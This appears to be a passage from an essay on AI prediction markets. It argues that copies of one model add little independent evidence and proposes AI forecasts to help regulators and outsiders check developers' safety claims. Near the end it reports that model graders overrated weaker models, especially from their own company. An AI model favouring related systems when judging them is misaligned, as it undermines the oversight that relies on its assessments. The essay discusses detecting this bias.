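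Alexander hopes that hundreds of AI agents betting on each question will make prices nearly as accurate as possible. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiment, copies of a small language model traded on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 40 copies did no better. Combining two different models raised the number of effectively independent forecasters from 1.4 to about 2.2. The models were old and the questions were not forecasts, so the exact figures may not apply to real markets. But real markets have the same basic problem, because adding traders helps only if they know different things.

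When forecasters copy each other, their agreement can look like more independent evidence than it is. If one AI trader's mistake leaves a contract at 40 cents, and ten other systems that stay close to the market price give forecasts between 41% and 43%, an observer might count eleven independent opinions, although the ten add little to the first.

Human crowds could also absorb the models' errors. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but their movement towards the correct answer explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are more skilled forecasters than most people who ask a chatbot about the future.

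### Forecasts as an aid to oversight

AI forecasters could still help people supervise companies, governments and AI systems, even when nobody can fully check the forecasts. For early warning, a regulator could ask about 500 possible harms every week, which would cost about $208,000 a year at $8 a forecast. If the estimated chance of one harm rose from 1% to 5%, inspectors would know to investigate it and could check the facts behind the change themselves. The regulator could ask for two probabilities, one if it acts and one if it doesn't, to avoid mistaking a successful warning for a false alarm.

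Governments could also ask AI forecasters about the effects of policies before adopting them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander suggests asking how cutting police budgets would affect crime and how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. Forecasts on causal questions like these are hard to score, but randomised experiments provide some causal questions with results that researchers can score against. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, which found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. A government could build up a record for an AI by having it forecast the result of each policy trial before publication. Success on small trials wouldn't guarantee success on a national policy, but it would be better evidence than a record on elections.

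Advance predictions could also help outsiders check AI developers' claims. Suppose a developer says it is 95% confident in each of 20 safety claims, such as that outside testers will not get past a new safeguard within a month. An independent forecaster gives its own probabilities, and both sides publish them before the tests. If only 14 of the claims hold, the developer was almost certainly overconfident. If the claims were independent of one another and each had a 95% chance of holding, six or more would fail only about once in 3,000 times. The claims the two sides disagree on most would be good ones to test first.

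Forecasters have a poor record on AI progress, so a regulator would have reason to start with claims that tests can settle within weeks. It would also need to check the forecaster's independence, because many scaffolds run on models from the developers they might have to judge. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' exam answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. To help detect this kind of bias in forecasts, the regulator could give the forecaster the same evidence about a safety claim several times, changing only the developer's name, and see whether the probability changes.
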